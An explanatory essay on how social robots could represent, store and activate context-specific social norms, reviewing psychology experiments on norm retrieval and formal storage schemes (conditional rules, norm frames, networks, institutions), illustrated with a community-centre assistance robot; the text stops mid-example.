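# How robots store social norms by context and activate the ones that apply

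## What it means for a norm to apply and to be active

Social norms are the informal rules that people in a group use to regulate one another's behaviour, and most apply only in certain settings. People speak quietly in a library, queue in a café and sit still through a funeral speech, usually without working out which rules apply. A robot that shares these places with people must also select the right norms, because it may store hundreds and only a handful are relevant to what it is doing at any moment.

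*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) describes a phone ringing in a library. Its owner answers quickly, whispers "hold on" and walks out to take the call. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that the situation brought several norms to the owner's mind, including that one should answer when someone calls, that one must not talk on the phone in a library, and that one may whisper there briefly. The owner would hold the whole conversation at the desk if they thought only of answering, or let the phone ring if they thought only of the ban on phone talk. The permission to whisper lets them answer without having the conversation in the library, but only if they have all three norms in mind at once. The library's norms no longer apply outside, so the owner goes back to a normal voice there.

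### What counts as a norm

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow it (prevalence) and enough of them demand that others follow it (normative demand). People often punish violations, but the definition does not require punishment, so a community could keep a norm for generations without sanctioning anyone.

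Norms differ from preferences and habits because people demand that others follow them. Many people put milk in their coffee without insisting that others do so, but they do insist that others queue at the counter. In another of Malle and colleagues' examples, many people at the beach on a hot day eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) makes the same point with tooth brushing, a habit that millions share but that none of them keeps up because others do. A robot that learned norms only by counting what people do would treat putting milk in coffee as a norm, just like queueing. Values such as fairness or dignity also differ from norms, because they cover a wide range of actions across many contexts, while a norm ties a particular instruction to a particular kind of situation.

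Philosophers disagree about the prevalence condition, as Lawless describes in *Social Norms and Social Practices*. On one common view, a norm exists only where people generally conform to it. Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors hold that general approval is enough, provided people also know that the others approve, so a norm could exist even if secret violations were widespread. A study of the Ik, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, gives their view some support. The Ik were starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone to avoid having to share their catch. Hardly anyone was sharing, but the norm of sharing explains why they went to such trouble to avoid company.

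The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri instead ties norms to beliefs. On her account, people prefer to follow a social norm provided they believe that most others follow it and that most others think they ought to. These beliefs can be wrong. In one set of interviews that the encyclopedia cites, all the landlords were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be.

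The definition by Malle and colleagues is probably good enough for building a robot, since a machine can estimate both of its conditions by watching people and asking them. It doesn't specify how many followers are "enough", which matters in cases such as a reading room where everybody disapproves of phone calls but half the visitors make them. Malle and colleagues note that demand sometimes stays strong while compliance declines. In the reading room, a robot should probably go by the demand, because visitors who take calls themselves may still object to a machine that talks.

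### Prescriptions, prohibitions, permissions and their contexts

Norms come in at least three types. A prescription states what one should do, a prohibition what one must not do, and a permission what one may do. Sarathy and colleagues write all three in one format:

$$C_1, \dots, C_n \Rightarrow D(A)$$

Here the *C*s are conditions on the context, *A* is an action or a state, and *D* marks *A* as obligatory, forbidden or permissible. For example, "if X is in a library, X is forbidden to yell" and "if X is in a library, X may read" are both norms in this format.

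Permission can mean either that an act is not forbidden or that it is optional. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, takes "obligatory", "impermissible" and "optional" as basic and defines "permissible" as whatever is not impermissible. By this definition an obligatory act is also permissible, which is logically correct but not what people usually mean by "may". In everyday use, a permitted act is optional, like the whisper in the library, where the owner of the phone may whisper or say nothing. Malle and colleagues use this everyday sense in a scale that runs from 0 for prohibited to 1 for prescribed, with permitted at 0.5. The scale also allows for degrees. English speakers distinguish what people merely frown upon from what they forbid, and a robot that treated both alike would misjudge many situations.

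In the scheme that Malle and colleagues propose, each type of norm affects an agent's planning differently. A prescription creates a goal, with a priority that depends on how strongly the community demands it. A permission confirms a goal the agent already has. A prohibition stops the agent from pursuing a goal if doing so would involve a prohibited action or consequence. In principle, the agent would therefore have to compare every step of every candidate plan with every prohibition it stores, and Malle and colleagues warn that the computation could explode. They recommend restricting the contexts a robot may find itself in and relying mostly on the current context's prescriptions to guide it. Both remedies require the robot to identify the norms of that context.

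Malle and colleagues list the space, the time, the type of event, who is present and in what role, and the agent's own role as parts of a context, but they do not regard the list as complete. A change in any one part can change which norms hold, even if the other parts stay the same.

A community centre with a café, a reading room and a hall might use an assistance robot to carry trays, set out chairs, show visitors the way and make announcements. In the café and the reading room, the robot can work out most of what it needs to know from the location alone. The hall is harder because the centre uses it for shared meals, club meetings and memorial services, sometimes all on the same day. What counts as decent behaviour changes with the event, even though the walls and much of the furniture stay the same. Norms also depend on roles. Mourners at a memorial service may expect one another to sign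 the book of condolence, but nobody expects the robot to sign it.

### Four questions about one norm

At noon on most days, a robot enters a hall and announces aloud that the café is serving lunch. One day, a memorial service has overrun and the people in the hall are sitting in silence. The norm against speaking aloud during a service applies to the robot as much as to anyone else. If the robot makes its announcement anyway, at least four different failures could explain it.

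One is that the robot has the wrong idea of when the norm applies. Whether it applies is a fact about the situation and the community, and the contents of the robot's memory do not change it. Olson's logic expresses the idea in a single step:

$$c \wedge \mathrm{Obl}(b, c) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Obl}(b)$$

If context *c* holds and behaviour *b* is obligatory in *c*, then *b* is obligatory. The context itself need not be obligatory. Nobody has to hold a memorial service, but if there is one, its norms bind the people at it. The robot's stored version of a norm can differ from the norm itself. Suppose its designers entered a rule against speaking while someone gives a eulogy. When nobody is giving one, the robot would find no rule against announcing lunch, even though the service is still going on. If they had instead entered a rule of silence in the hall, the robot would behave correctly at the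 service but would wrongly stay silent at the next club lunch there.

Even if the designers stored the norm correctly, it is applicable but not active until the robot retrieves it. The robot might look in on a service, see rows of chairs and a person standing at the front, mistake the gathering for a club meeting and never retrieve the norms of a service. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren drew this distinction for people in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990). They argued that norms are not uniformly in force and that they motivate behaviour mainly when something has drawn attention to them. Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini later found in three experiments that people kept to the norm against littering only when they were focused on it.

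Olson calls a norm active in every situation where its context holds, and Sarathy and colleagues write that a library norm "is activated" when the agent is in the library. Both phrases describe applicability, since a norm can hold in a room while nobody there is thinking of it. Sarathy and colleagues also remark that an agent may reason with only a subset of its norms at a time, which describes activation in the psychological sense. We need separate words for the two to describe the robot at the hall door, because the norm applied to it but had no effect.

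An active norm can also be outweighed. Perhaps the kitchen once complained about cold food, and someone gave the lunch announcement a very high priority. The robot then retrieves the norm of silence, weighs it against its task and speaks. It has weighed them badly, but overriding an active norm is not always an error. If a mourner collapses, the robot ought to call for help as loudly as it can. Malle and colleagues would settle conflicts between norms by strength of demand, so that the agent keeps the overall seriousness of its violations as low as possible. Olson lists three rules of thumb from research on artificial agents, which favour the more specific norm, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. Specificity does not help the owner of the phone, because neither "someone is calling" nor "in a library" is a narrower case of the other. The owner avoids having to rank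 the norms by finding a course of action that respects them all. That is often the best outcome, but an agent can reach it only if the relevant norms are active together.

The design needs a separate place for weighing because knowing a norm is different from being motivated to follow it. *Supplement to The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Kelly, Westra and Setman, 2025) shows a model of the human mind with one box for a database of norms and the capacity to reason about them, another for the motivation to comply, and a third for the motivation to punish. In this model, a person could retrieve a norm, use it to condemn a neighbour and keep breaking it themselves.

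The remaining failure is in execution. The robot recognises the service, retrieves the norm and correctly decides to delay lunch and leave the hall, but its reversing alarm breaks the silence as it backs out.

To the mourners, all of these failures amount to a machine making noise during the service, but they need different repairs. The first needs a better-worded norm, the misread gathering needs better recognition or retrieval, the cold-food problem needs different priorities, and the beeping needs a switch. Adding more norms to the store would not help with the last three. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) sort the errors of AI planners in simulated scenes in a roughly similar way, with separate labels for misreading the scene, failing to infer the norm, trading it off badly against the goal, and failing to turn it into action.

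Good behaviour is just as ambiguous, since a robot with a broken loudspeaker will stay silent through a memorial service whether or not a norm is active. Malle and colleagues reserve the term "norm compliance" for an agent that knows the community follows and demands the behaviour and that tries to follow the norm for that reason. By this standard, silence alone is weak evidence that a norm was active. Better evidence is whether the behaviour changes with the situation, for instance whether the same robot announces lunch when the hall holds a chess club.

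### From cue to action and back

When all goes well, the robot at the hall door first perceives cues: candles, a framed photograph, dark clothes and people sitting without talking. It may also have the centre's booking calendar. From these it infers the context, a memorial service at which its role is to help. This context activates the norms the robot has stored for such occasions, which are to keep silent, stay out of the aisle and hold the door for people who leave early. The robot weighs these norms against its errand and waits outside. Some designs instead link single cues directly to single norms, so that the photograph and the candles activate the norm of silence without the robot identifying the occasion.

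The robot must keep updating its set of active norms after it acts. When the people in the hall stand up, someone opens the curtains, and volunteers bring in tea, the norm of silence stops applying. The robot then has to remove that norm from the active set, or it will keep waiting in the corridor while the soup gets cold.

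## How people bring to mind the norms of a setting

Much like the robot, people at a memorial service have to retrieve the norms of the occasion when they arrive and stop applying them when tea is served. Psychologists have to infer how this memory works by showing people a setting and recording which norms they name, how fast they recognise other norms, and how they behave afterwards. *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) reports what are probably the most direct experiments. In one task, people had to recall a scene's norms unaided, and in the other they only had to recognise them.

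### Naming the norms of a scene

The generation task used pictures of eight public scenes: a library, a boardroom, a beach, a cave, a restaurant, a public restroom, a jogging path and a vegetable harvest. The researchers recruited 121 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 119. Each person saw four of the pictures. A sentence before each picture gave them a role, such as farm worker, because a waiter and a customer follow different norms in the same restaurant. They then had up to 60 seconds to type as many answers as they could to one question, the same for all four pictures. Some people answered a question about prescriptions, "What are you supposed to do here?" Others listed what they were allowed to do, or what they were not allowed to do. Two coders then grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "be quiet"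 and "be silent".

People typed about six norms per picture, two thirds of them in the first 30 seconds. They listed fewer prohibitions (4.95 on average) than prescriptions (6.37) or permissions (7.03), and agreed less about which prohibitions applied. Among the ten most common answers for each scene, an average of 37% of the people who answered the question about prescriptions named each prescription, compared with 27% for prohibitions.

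The researchers also measured how specific the norms were to each scene. They took the ten most common prescriptions for every scene, 80 in all, and found that 87.5% appeared on only one scene's list. For prohibitions, the figure was 48.8%.

Sarathy and colleagues (2017) give examples of what people typed. Their paper comes from the same research programme and uses the same scenes, so it doesn't independently confirm these results. Of the people who listed what is allowed in a library, 84% named reading and 68% named studying, usually among their first answers. Only 32% named being quiet, and they tended to name it late. The seven most common permissions for the library did not overlap with the seven most common for the jogging path.

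Being quiet is an odd thing to list as a permission, since a library requires it. Strictly speaking, anything required is also permitted, so every prescription for a scene could also have appeared among its permissions, but 37.5% of the top prescriptions did not. People seem to have taken "allowed" in its everyday sense of optional, and to have searched their memory for different things depending on the question.

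In a larger follow-up, with 120 people for each type of norm and 30 seconds per picture, Malle and colleagues checked whether people had just typed whatever the picture reminded them of and presented it as a norm. They asked some participants what came to mind in each scene, without mentioning norms. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most common prescriptions matched any of the ten most common associations. What people wanted to do in a scene overlapped more with the prescriptions, but the two lists were still clearly different.

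Malle and colleagues give a figure only for the restaurant scene, but the distinction between associations and norms matters for anyone who builds a norm store. Tables and chairs are closely associated in memory, and, as Malle and colleagues point out, we are expected to eat at tables and sit on chairs. A robot that knew only which things go together could not tell which to eat at and which to sit on.

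### Recognising a norm when somebody suggests it

The recognition task used the same eight pictures and a new online sample of 360 people, 322 after the researchers excluded those with unusable answers. Each participant again saw four scenes. Under each picture, 14 actions appeared one at a time, and the participant answered yes or no to a question such as "Are you supposed to do this here?" Seven of the actions were common answers for that scene in the generation task, and the other seven were common answers for different scenes. For example, people judging what is permitted in the library considered reading and studying, as well as washing hands (from the restroom) and filling boxes (from the harvest).

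If the picture has already activated the scene's own norms, people should accept those norms quickly, because they only have to match the words on the screen to something they have in mind. They should take longer to judge an action from another scene, because they first have to search their memory for a norm about it.

| | Prescriptions | Permissions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, action from this scene | 95% | 98% | 83% |
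| Accepted, action from another scene | 51% | 65% | 68% |
| Time to accept, action from this scene | 1087 ms | 1095 ms | 1522 ms |
| Time to accept, action from another scene | 1330 ms | 1318 ms | 1374 ms |

As expected, people accepted prescriptions and permissions faster when they belonged to the scene in front of them. For prescriptions, the difference was almost a quarter of a second. But people were slower to accept prohibitions that belonged to the scene than ones that didn't.

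Malle and colleagues also measured how well people told a scene's own norms from the rest. Acceptance rates alone can mislead here, because some people say yes to nearly everything. The researchers used a standard measure from signal detection theory, d′ ("d-prime"), which allows for this:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

*H* is the share of the scene's own actions that a person accepts, *F* is the share of actions from other scenes that they accept, and *z* converts each share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Somebody who accepts both kinds of action equally often scores 0, however many they accept. For prohibitions, the shares in the table are 83% and 68%, which convert to about 0.95 and 0.47. Their difference, d′, is a little under 0.5. Malle and colleagues report an average d′ of 0.50 for prohibitions and 1.44 for prescriptions.

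### Why prohibitions might come to mind differently

Prescriptions come to mind first even though people often react more strongly to bad things than to good ones. Malle and colleagues suggest that this is because prescriptions are more useful on arrival. Somebody who enters a room needs to know what to do there, and would gain little from a list of everything they must not do, most of which would never have occurred to them. On this account, people recall a setting's prescriptions directly from the scene, but retrieve a prohibition only once they consider the action it forbids. A mourner whose phone buzzes, for example, thinks of answering it and only then remembers that this is forbidden. A robot could retrieve norms in the same way, and a later section discusses the consequences for planning.

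The best evidence for this account is the missing speed advantage for prohibitions. Slow answers alone would be weak evidence, since "Are you forbidden to do this here?" may simply be an awkward question, and people did take about 100 milliseconds longer over "not allowed" than over "forbidden". But an awkward question should slow down both kinds of answer and leave a gap between them, and here the gap vanished. The gap also reversed, which is harder to explain, and Malle and colleagues don't claim to have an explanation. They mention a replication in progress with new scenes, in which people accepted both kinds of prohibition equally slowly, as the theory predicts.

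The difference in d′ is weaker evidence than it looks. About half of the top prohibitions had turned up in more than one scene, so people may have accepted prohibitions from other scenes because they did apply. Malle and colleagues reply that people were also more reluctant to say yes to prohibitions in general, and conclude that people had difficulty telling prohibitions apart. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because the calculation treats every yes to an action from another scene as a false alarm. If a prohibition that people listed for the restaurant also holds in the library, saying yes to it for the library is correct but still lowers d′, so even someone who knew the norms perfectly could get a low score.

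The speed advantage itself may also come from simple association, with no norm involved. People have often seen somebody reading in a library and have rarely seen anybody yelling there, so the picture might speed up responses to the word "reading" just because the two go together. This would also account for the prohibitions, since people seldom see most forbidden acts in the places where they are forbidden. The follow-up with "what comes to mind" concerned only the generation task. A similar control would be easy to run for the recognition task by showing the same pictures and actions and asking whether people usually do this here.

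Even if the difference is real, it may have more to do with how people phrase norms than with the behaviour the norms govern. "Be quiet" is a prescription and "don't talk" is a prohibition, but they require nearly the same behaviour, and Malle and colleagues give them as variants of one norm. Somebody who has stored the library's norm as "be quiet" might think of it at the door, but if they had stored it as "don't talk", they might remember it only when they started to talk. The experiments did not compare the two phrasings.

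The choice of scenes limits what can be concluded from the percentages. A cave and a boardroom share few norms because they are such different places. Eight kinds of eating place would presumably have produced far more overlap, although Malle and colleagues note that even formal and informal restaurants differ. They add that dangerous places might bring to mind more prohibitions than the everyday ones they used. People also accepted about half of the prescriptions from other scenes, which suggests that norms are less specific to their settings than the figure of 87.5% implies. For the robot in the community centre, the most serious gap is that every picture showed a different place, so neither task covered a case like the hall, where a club lunch and a memorial service are held in the same room.

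The experiments also provide little evidence about how people organise norms in memory. The only hint is that people tended to type widely shared norms earlier, but the correlation was weak (−0.26). Malle and colleagues leave open whether norms are linked to one another or several become active together because the same features of a setting activate each one.

### Activation when nobody asks

In both tasks, the experimenters asked people about norms. The results show that people can give the norms of a library when asked, but no one asks a visitor who walks into a reading room. Older experiments tried to find out whether a setting brings its norms to mind unprompted.

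*The Silence of the Library* (Aarts and Dijksterhuis, 2003) reported three experiments of this kind. In one, 50 students looked at a picture for 30 seconds. Some saw a library and believed they would go there afterwards. Others saw the same library but expected no visit, and a third group saw an empty railway platform that they expected to visit. All of them then decided, as fast as they could, whether strings of letters were real words. Students who expected to visit the library recognised words such as "quiet" and "whisper" in 524 milliseconds on average, compared with 568 for those who only looked at the library and 578 for those who saw the platform. On unrelated words the three groups did not differ reliably.

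The next experiment measured behaviour. After seeing the same pictures, 69 students read ten words aloud into a microphone. Those who expected to go to the library spoke at about 83.2 decibels, and the other two groups at about 84.5. The effect is small, less than half the difference between the men and the women in the sample. It did not depend on how often the students had visited a library in the past month, which Aarts and Dijksterhuis take to mean that people can learn the norms of a place well without much practice there.

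The third experiment tested table manners. It first measured how quickly students connected a picture of an exclusive restaurant with words such as "well-mannered". A month later, the students ate a crumbly biscuit in front of a hidden camera. Those who had just seen the restaurant picture and expected to visit the restaurant brushed away crumbs 1.79 times on average, compared with 0.60 times for those who had seen a picture of a railway platform. Within the restaurant group, the students who had made the connection fastest a month earlier cleaned up the most.

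Aarts and Dijksterhuis conclude that a setting activates its norms only for people who plan to do something there. Somebody who passes the library on the way to the cafeteria has no reason to lower their voice. If this is right, a robot's errand should help determine which norms it activates. A robot that glimpses bookshelves through an open door while carrying trays to the café can mostly ignore the norms of the reading room.

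The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Each group contained only about 20 students, and the main result of each experiment only narrowly passed the conventional test of significance. The finding that the plan matters is also odd. Words speed up the recognition of related words in many experiments, so one would expect a picture of a library to make "quiet" a little easier to recognise even for students with no plan to go. The norm may depend on the plan, or the groups may have been too small to reveal a weaker effect.

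No independent team seems to have published an exact repeat of the library experiments. Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers (2003), in *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments*, ran two follow-up experiments on whether the effect depends on a person's tendency to conform, but two of the three had run the original study. Joly, Stapel and Lindenberg (2008), in *Silence and Table Manners*, reported that the norms of libraries and restaurants become more relevant to people who plan to go there, and also when the pictures contain people or traces of them, such as a glass of wine on a table. They were a different group, but Diederik Stapel was found in 2011 to have committed fraud on a massive scale (Bhaskaran, *Can thinking of a professor really make you smarter?*), so their study shouldn't count as evidence unless somebody repeats it.

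Similar experiments have also replicated poorly. Aarts and Dijksterhuis based their reasoning partly on a 1996 report that students walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), the two original studies had 30 participants each and found very large effects. Dijksterhuis and others found a much smaller, statistically insignificant effect in 1998, and another team failed to reproduce the effect in 2012. Dijksterhuis had also reported that people do better on a knowledge test after thinking about professors. Nine experiments failed to replicate that effect, according to Scientific American's *Disputed Results a Fresh Blow for Social Psychology*. None of these failures concerns libraries, and a norm that people have known since childhood may well influence them more than a list of words. But the library experiments used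 similar methods and similarly small samples, so their results are best treated as a hypothesis that still needs a proper test.

### What litter reminds people of

Cialdini and colleagues avoided some of these problems by watching people in public places, usually in larger numbers. To test their claim that norms affect behaviour mainly when something draws attention to them, they left handbills on car windscreens in a parking garage and recorded whether drivers dropped them on the ground. Some drivers first saw a person working for the experimenters throw away a handbill, which made them look at the floor. If the floor was already covered in litter, 54% of these drivers littered, compared with 32% of those who had seen nobody do it. If the floor was clean, the figures were 6% and 14%. Seeing somebody litter seemed to have opposite effects depending on whether other people had already littered.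 The difference between the two effects was statistically significant, although neither effect was significant by itself.

In another version, the experimenters left the same quantity of litter in the garage but swept it into piles. Among drivers who saw somebody drop a handbill, 18% littered when the litter was in piles, compared with 45% when it was scattered. In the previous section's terms, scattered litter is a cue to prevalence because it suggests that many people litter there, while swept piles are a cue to demand because they suggest that somebody objects. A robot that only counted pieces of paper would miss this difference.

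In the best-known experiment, 484 dormitory residents found fliers in their mailboxes. When the floor was clean, 10.7% dropped the flier. When it was clean except for a single piece of watermelon rind, 3.6% did. Cialdini and colleagues argued that the rind drew attention to how clean everything else was.

This result has not held up. Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the focus theory of normative conduct as tested by Cialdini*, ran two preregistered field experiments and one online experiment, with 1,798 participants in all. They did find less littering in clean places than in littered ones. But a single piece of litter made people litter more, about as much as they did in a fully littered place. In the online experiment, the single piece did make the norm against littering more salient. People can apparently have a norm in mind and still break it more often.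 The litter may remind them of the norm but also give them evidence that somebody got away with ignoring it. A visitor who chats on the phone in the reading room could affect the others in the same two ways.

The general claim about attention has better support than the watermelon rind finding. The three follow-up experiments by Cialdini and colleagues supported it in 552 adults, using several ways of directing attention to the norm, including physical arousal. However, the original team ran these experiments, so a large independent test would be useful.

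Many psychologists think of memory as a network in which activating one idea partly activates its neighbours, a process known as spreading activation. If people store norms this way, reminding them of one norm should make related norms more active too. In one of the 1990 studies, Cialdini and colleagues tested this outside a public library using handbills with different messages. They had previously asked students how close various norms were to the norm against littering. Of the people whose handbill asked them not to litter, 10% dropped it. The figure rose to 15% for a message about recycling, 18% for one about switching off lights, 22% for one about voting, and 25% for an advertisement for art museums, which contained no norm.

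The percentages follow the expected order, and the overall trend was significant. But only the first and last messages differed significantly, and just eight or nine people littered in each of the three groups between them. Recycling is also about waste, so a handbill on recycling could make people think about their rubbish even if the norms on recycling and littering aren't linked. The study is consistent with a network of norms but is far from showing that one exists.

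### Scripts and their rivals

None of these experiments explains how a person gets from candles and dark clothes to the norm of silence. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Cristina Bicchieri proposes that people who enter a situation compare it with ones they remember and place it in a category, such as a funeral. The category calls up a script, along with its norms. A script is stored knowledge of how such occasions usually go, who plays which part, and what the participants expect of one another. People can do all this without deliberating, although they may stop to reason if the situation is unfamiliar or something seems wrong. If they choose the wrong category, they follow the norms of some other occasion.

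Scripts have an advantage over a plain list of norms because they put events in order. A person with a script for memorial services knows that the speeches come first and the tea afterwards, and can relax the norm of silence at the right moment without deciding that the setting has changed. Scripts might also help explain why prohibitions come to mind less readily, since a script mostly contains what people do on an occasion, not what they refrain from doing. This is only a conjecture, and the picture experiments can't confirm it, because people would give much the same answers if bookshelves called up the norm of quiet directly, without a category or script in between.

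It's also unclear how literally to take Bicchieri's theory of expectations. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, remark that many readers treat it as an idealised reconstruction of people's reasoning rather than a description of their actual mental steps. They also describe several rival theories. Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, and later Daniel Kelly and Taylor Davis, argue that humans evolved a special system for acquiring and complying with norms. Michael Tomasello traces norms to the ability to share goals with others. Jordan Theriault and colleagues think people work out what they should do by modelling what others expect of them. Matteo Colombo thinks ordinary learning from reward and punishment may be enough.

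The rival theories are mostly about how people learn norms and why they obey them, but they also differ in what it means for a norm to become active. In a special system with its own store, an active norm is an entry that the person has retrieved. Westra and Andrews suggest that norms people learn by instruction, such as a parent's reminders to say thank you, are stored in memory as sentences and become active as speech, aloud or in the head. Reward learning may involve no rule, only a record of which actions tend to bring pleasant or unpleasant reactions. In their example, someone who stands still on an escalator gets jostled by people walking past and gradually comes to prefer walking.

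Westra and Andrews think all of these mechanisms probably exist, and that different norms, and different people following the same norm, depend on different ones. They recommend that researchers start with patterns of behaviour that a community maintains through social pressure, then investigate what produces each pattern. Their main argument is that theorists have never agreed on what the supposed single capacity for normative thinking consists of. Their position is reasonable but hard to test, because almost any result would be compatible with it. The difference between prescriptions and prohibitions, if it is real, would fit it well. Westra and Andrews point out that outsiders can't easily observe a prohibition that everybody obeys, and have to infer it from how people react when somebody breaks it. If people often learn prohibitions this way, they might well associate them more with the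 act that provoked the reaction than with the place where it happened.

Pluralism also affects how much we can learn from the picture experiments. The person on the escalator follows a norm every morning but may never have put it into words. They might leave that norm out if they were shown a photograph of an escalator and given 60 seconds to type what they are supposed to do there.

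## How norms are stored by setting, role and activity

Psychologists have not settled how people store norms, but robot designers still have to choose a format that lets a robot retrieve the right norm for a situation. The format affects how easily they can add norms later, reuse them in other rooms and find out why the robot acted as it did. Three norms from the community centre help show how formats differ. Helpers at a memorial service must not speak aloud, café servers should clear away empty cups, and visitors to the reading room may whisper. The ban on speaking depends mainly on the event, the duty to clear cups on the agent's role, and the permission to whisper on the place.

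### Rules with conditions

The simplest store is a list of conditional rules. In the format of Sarathy and colleagues, with *O*, *F* and *P* for obligatory, forbidden and permissible, the centre's three norms look like this:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{service}(Y),\ \text{in}(Y,X),\ \text{helper}(X) &\Rightarrow F\ \text{speakAloud}(X)\\
\text{in}(\text{cafe},X),\ \text{server}(X) &\Rightarrow O\ \text{clearCups}(X)\\
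\text{in}(\text{readingRoom},X),\ \text{visitor}(X) &\Rightarrow P\ \text{whisper}(X)
\end{aligned}$$

*X* stands for any agent and *Y* for any place. The robot retrieves every rule whose conditions all hold according to its current beliefs. Sarathy and colleagues also attach an interval to each rule to record how well the evidence supports it, which matters when the robot is unsure of its norms.

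A robot can avoid reasoning with every rule at once if its rules are grouped into norm frames, which are sets of norms that share the same context conditions and the same type, such as prohibition or prescription. The bans on yelling and on talking in a library form one frame. At the centre, the ban on helpers speaking aloud could share a frame with the ban on helpers blocking the aisle, and the robot would then check the conditions only once for both. The helper's duty to hold the door for people who leave early would go into a different frame, because it is a prescription. If the ban on blocking the aisle held only while people were arriving, that extra condition would put it in a separate frame.

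Frames also help with learning. In the learning scheme of Sarathy and colleagues, a frame for a library might contain 14 candidate permissions. Each source of evidence, such as a student, a librarian or a sign at the entrance, supplies a yes or a no for each candidate, or leaves it unanswered. The robot can give more weight to the sources it trusts.

Rules become brittle as their conditions multiply. Suppose a robot detects each condition that holds 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It will recognise that a rule with two conditions applies about 90% of the time. With ten conditions, the figure drops to 60%:

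$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

When a norm's conditions are all joined by "and", one missed detail keeps the norm inactive, even if everything else in the hall suggests a memorial service. Exceptions make the list of conditions longer, since a helper may read out a letter from an absent relative or shout if there is a fire. Malle and colleagues find it implausible that human norms have such long chains of conditions. They think people more likely combine many features into one overall estimate of the context, so that a service without candles still counts as a service. A rule can stay short if another part of the robot makes this estimate and passes on the single condition "this is a memorial service", but the robot then depends on getting that one judgement right.

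The arrow in the rules is also a problem because, in ordinary logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false. "If there is a funeral in the café, everyone must sing" would therefore count as true in any café that never holds funerals. Malle and colleagues note that the arrow has several unattractive properties in reasoning about duties, and they offer an alternative, *D*(*A*, *C*), which relates an action directly to a context.

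Olson uses "norm frame" differently, for a single norm with separate slots for its context, behaviour and evaluation. People rarely state a complete norm at once, and slots let an agent store what it has heard and fill in the rest later. In Olson's example, Karli tells an artificial agent not to cook peppers with a plastic spatula, and later adds that she is fine with it if her newborn son is asleep. Olson enters the son's sleep as the context of the same norm, leaves the evaluation at "impermissible", and reads the result as permission to cook while he sleeps. But Olson defines a norm as active when its context holds, so the amended frame would forbid the spatula exactly when the boy is asleep. Karli stated an exception, which the agent needs to store as a second norm.

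Empty slots are also risky, because Olson treats an empty context as always true. If a volunteer tells the robot "don't speak" during a service and the robot stores the instruction without a context, it will also keep quiet at the next club lunch.

### Networks of norms

A network stores each norm as a node and links the norms that belong together. In Malle and colleagues' version, a node contains an instruction and how strongly the community demands it. The weight of a link is the probability that the two norms are active in the same context. "Don't speak aloud" would have strong links to "stay out of the aisle" and "hold the door for people who leave early". "Clear away empty cups" would belong to the cluster for serving in the café, and "you may whisper" to the cluster for the reading room.

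Designers would have to decide how to calculate the probability. Suppose the hall holds 200 events a year, ten of them memorial services, and the norms of silence and a clear aisle apply only at those ten. The two norms are then active together at 100% of the events where either is active, but at only 5% of all events, which makes the link look weak. The 100% figure is more useful for retrieval because it measures how likely a robot that has found one norm is to need the other.

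Malle and colleagues expect these networks to have a core of widely shared or important norms and a periphery of weaker ones. They also expect a "small-world" structure, in which each norm links to only a few others, mostly within dense clusters. Some norms would connect the clusters, so that any norm is only a few steps from any other. A core norm such as "hold the door for people with full hands" could connect the café to the hall and the reading room.

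The core, the clusters and the connecting norms are hypotheses about how people store norms. Malle and colleagues argue for them partly by analogy with networks of word meanings, which have a small-world structure. Their evidence is preliminary. When they drew a network of the prescriptions people listed for a library, the norms clustered together. Across their scenes, the share of people who named a norm ranged from 94% for the most common to 21% for the eighth most common. That fits a smooth decline with no boundary as well as it fits a core and a periphery.

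Prohibitions may account for most of the links between contexts, since they recurred across scenes far more often than prescriptions did in the picture experiments. Chi (2021), in *Dos and Don'ts in Social Contexts*, reported that prohibitions and prescriptions are organised differently.

Malle and colleagues suggest that core norms are more widely shared, more important, or both, but these two properties don't always occur together. Hardly anyone shown a picture of a library would list "leave when the fire alarm sounds", though few library norms matter more. A robot that built its core from how often people mention a norm would place this one outside the core.

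### Institutions and roles

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, store norms in packages that they call institutions. An institution in this sense is a description of a type of social situation, such as a football match or a purchase, and need not be an organisation. It consists of roles, actions, artefacts (the objects and places involved) and norms that connect them. The norms of the centre would belong to three institutions, one each for memorial services, café service and the reading room:

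$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{mustNot}(\text{Helper},\ \text{SpeakAloud},\ \text{Venue})\\
&\text{must}(\text{Server},\ \text{Clear},\ \text{Cup})\\
&\text{may}(\text{Visitor},\ \text{Whisper},\ \text{QuietRoom})
\end{aligned}$$

None of these norms is specific to a particular robot or room. A separate mapping, called the grounding, assigns people and robots to the roles, physical behaviours to the actions, and objects and places to the artefacts. Tomic and colleagues give the example of children who decide to play football in a meadow. The meadow becomes the pitch, two trees become goalposts, and a boy called Tom becomes the goalkeeper. Robots at a tournament could use the same institution with a different grounding.

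The same norm can therefore apply in many rooms. If the family moves the memorial service from the hall to the reading room, someone only has to change what "Venue" refers to, and every norm of the service applies there. The rule for the service above also works in any room, because its *Y* stands for any place. The advantage of an institution is that the designers change one mapping for all the norms and don't have to check that they wrote each rule generally enough.

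A change of role can alter the norms while the robot stays where it is. Suppose the robot is clearing tables in the café when a visitor in a wheelchair asks it to buy a coffee. The robot is now at the counter as a customer:

$$G(\text{robot}) = \text{Server} \quad \longrightarrow \quad G(\text{robot}) = \text{Customer}$$

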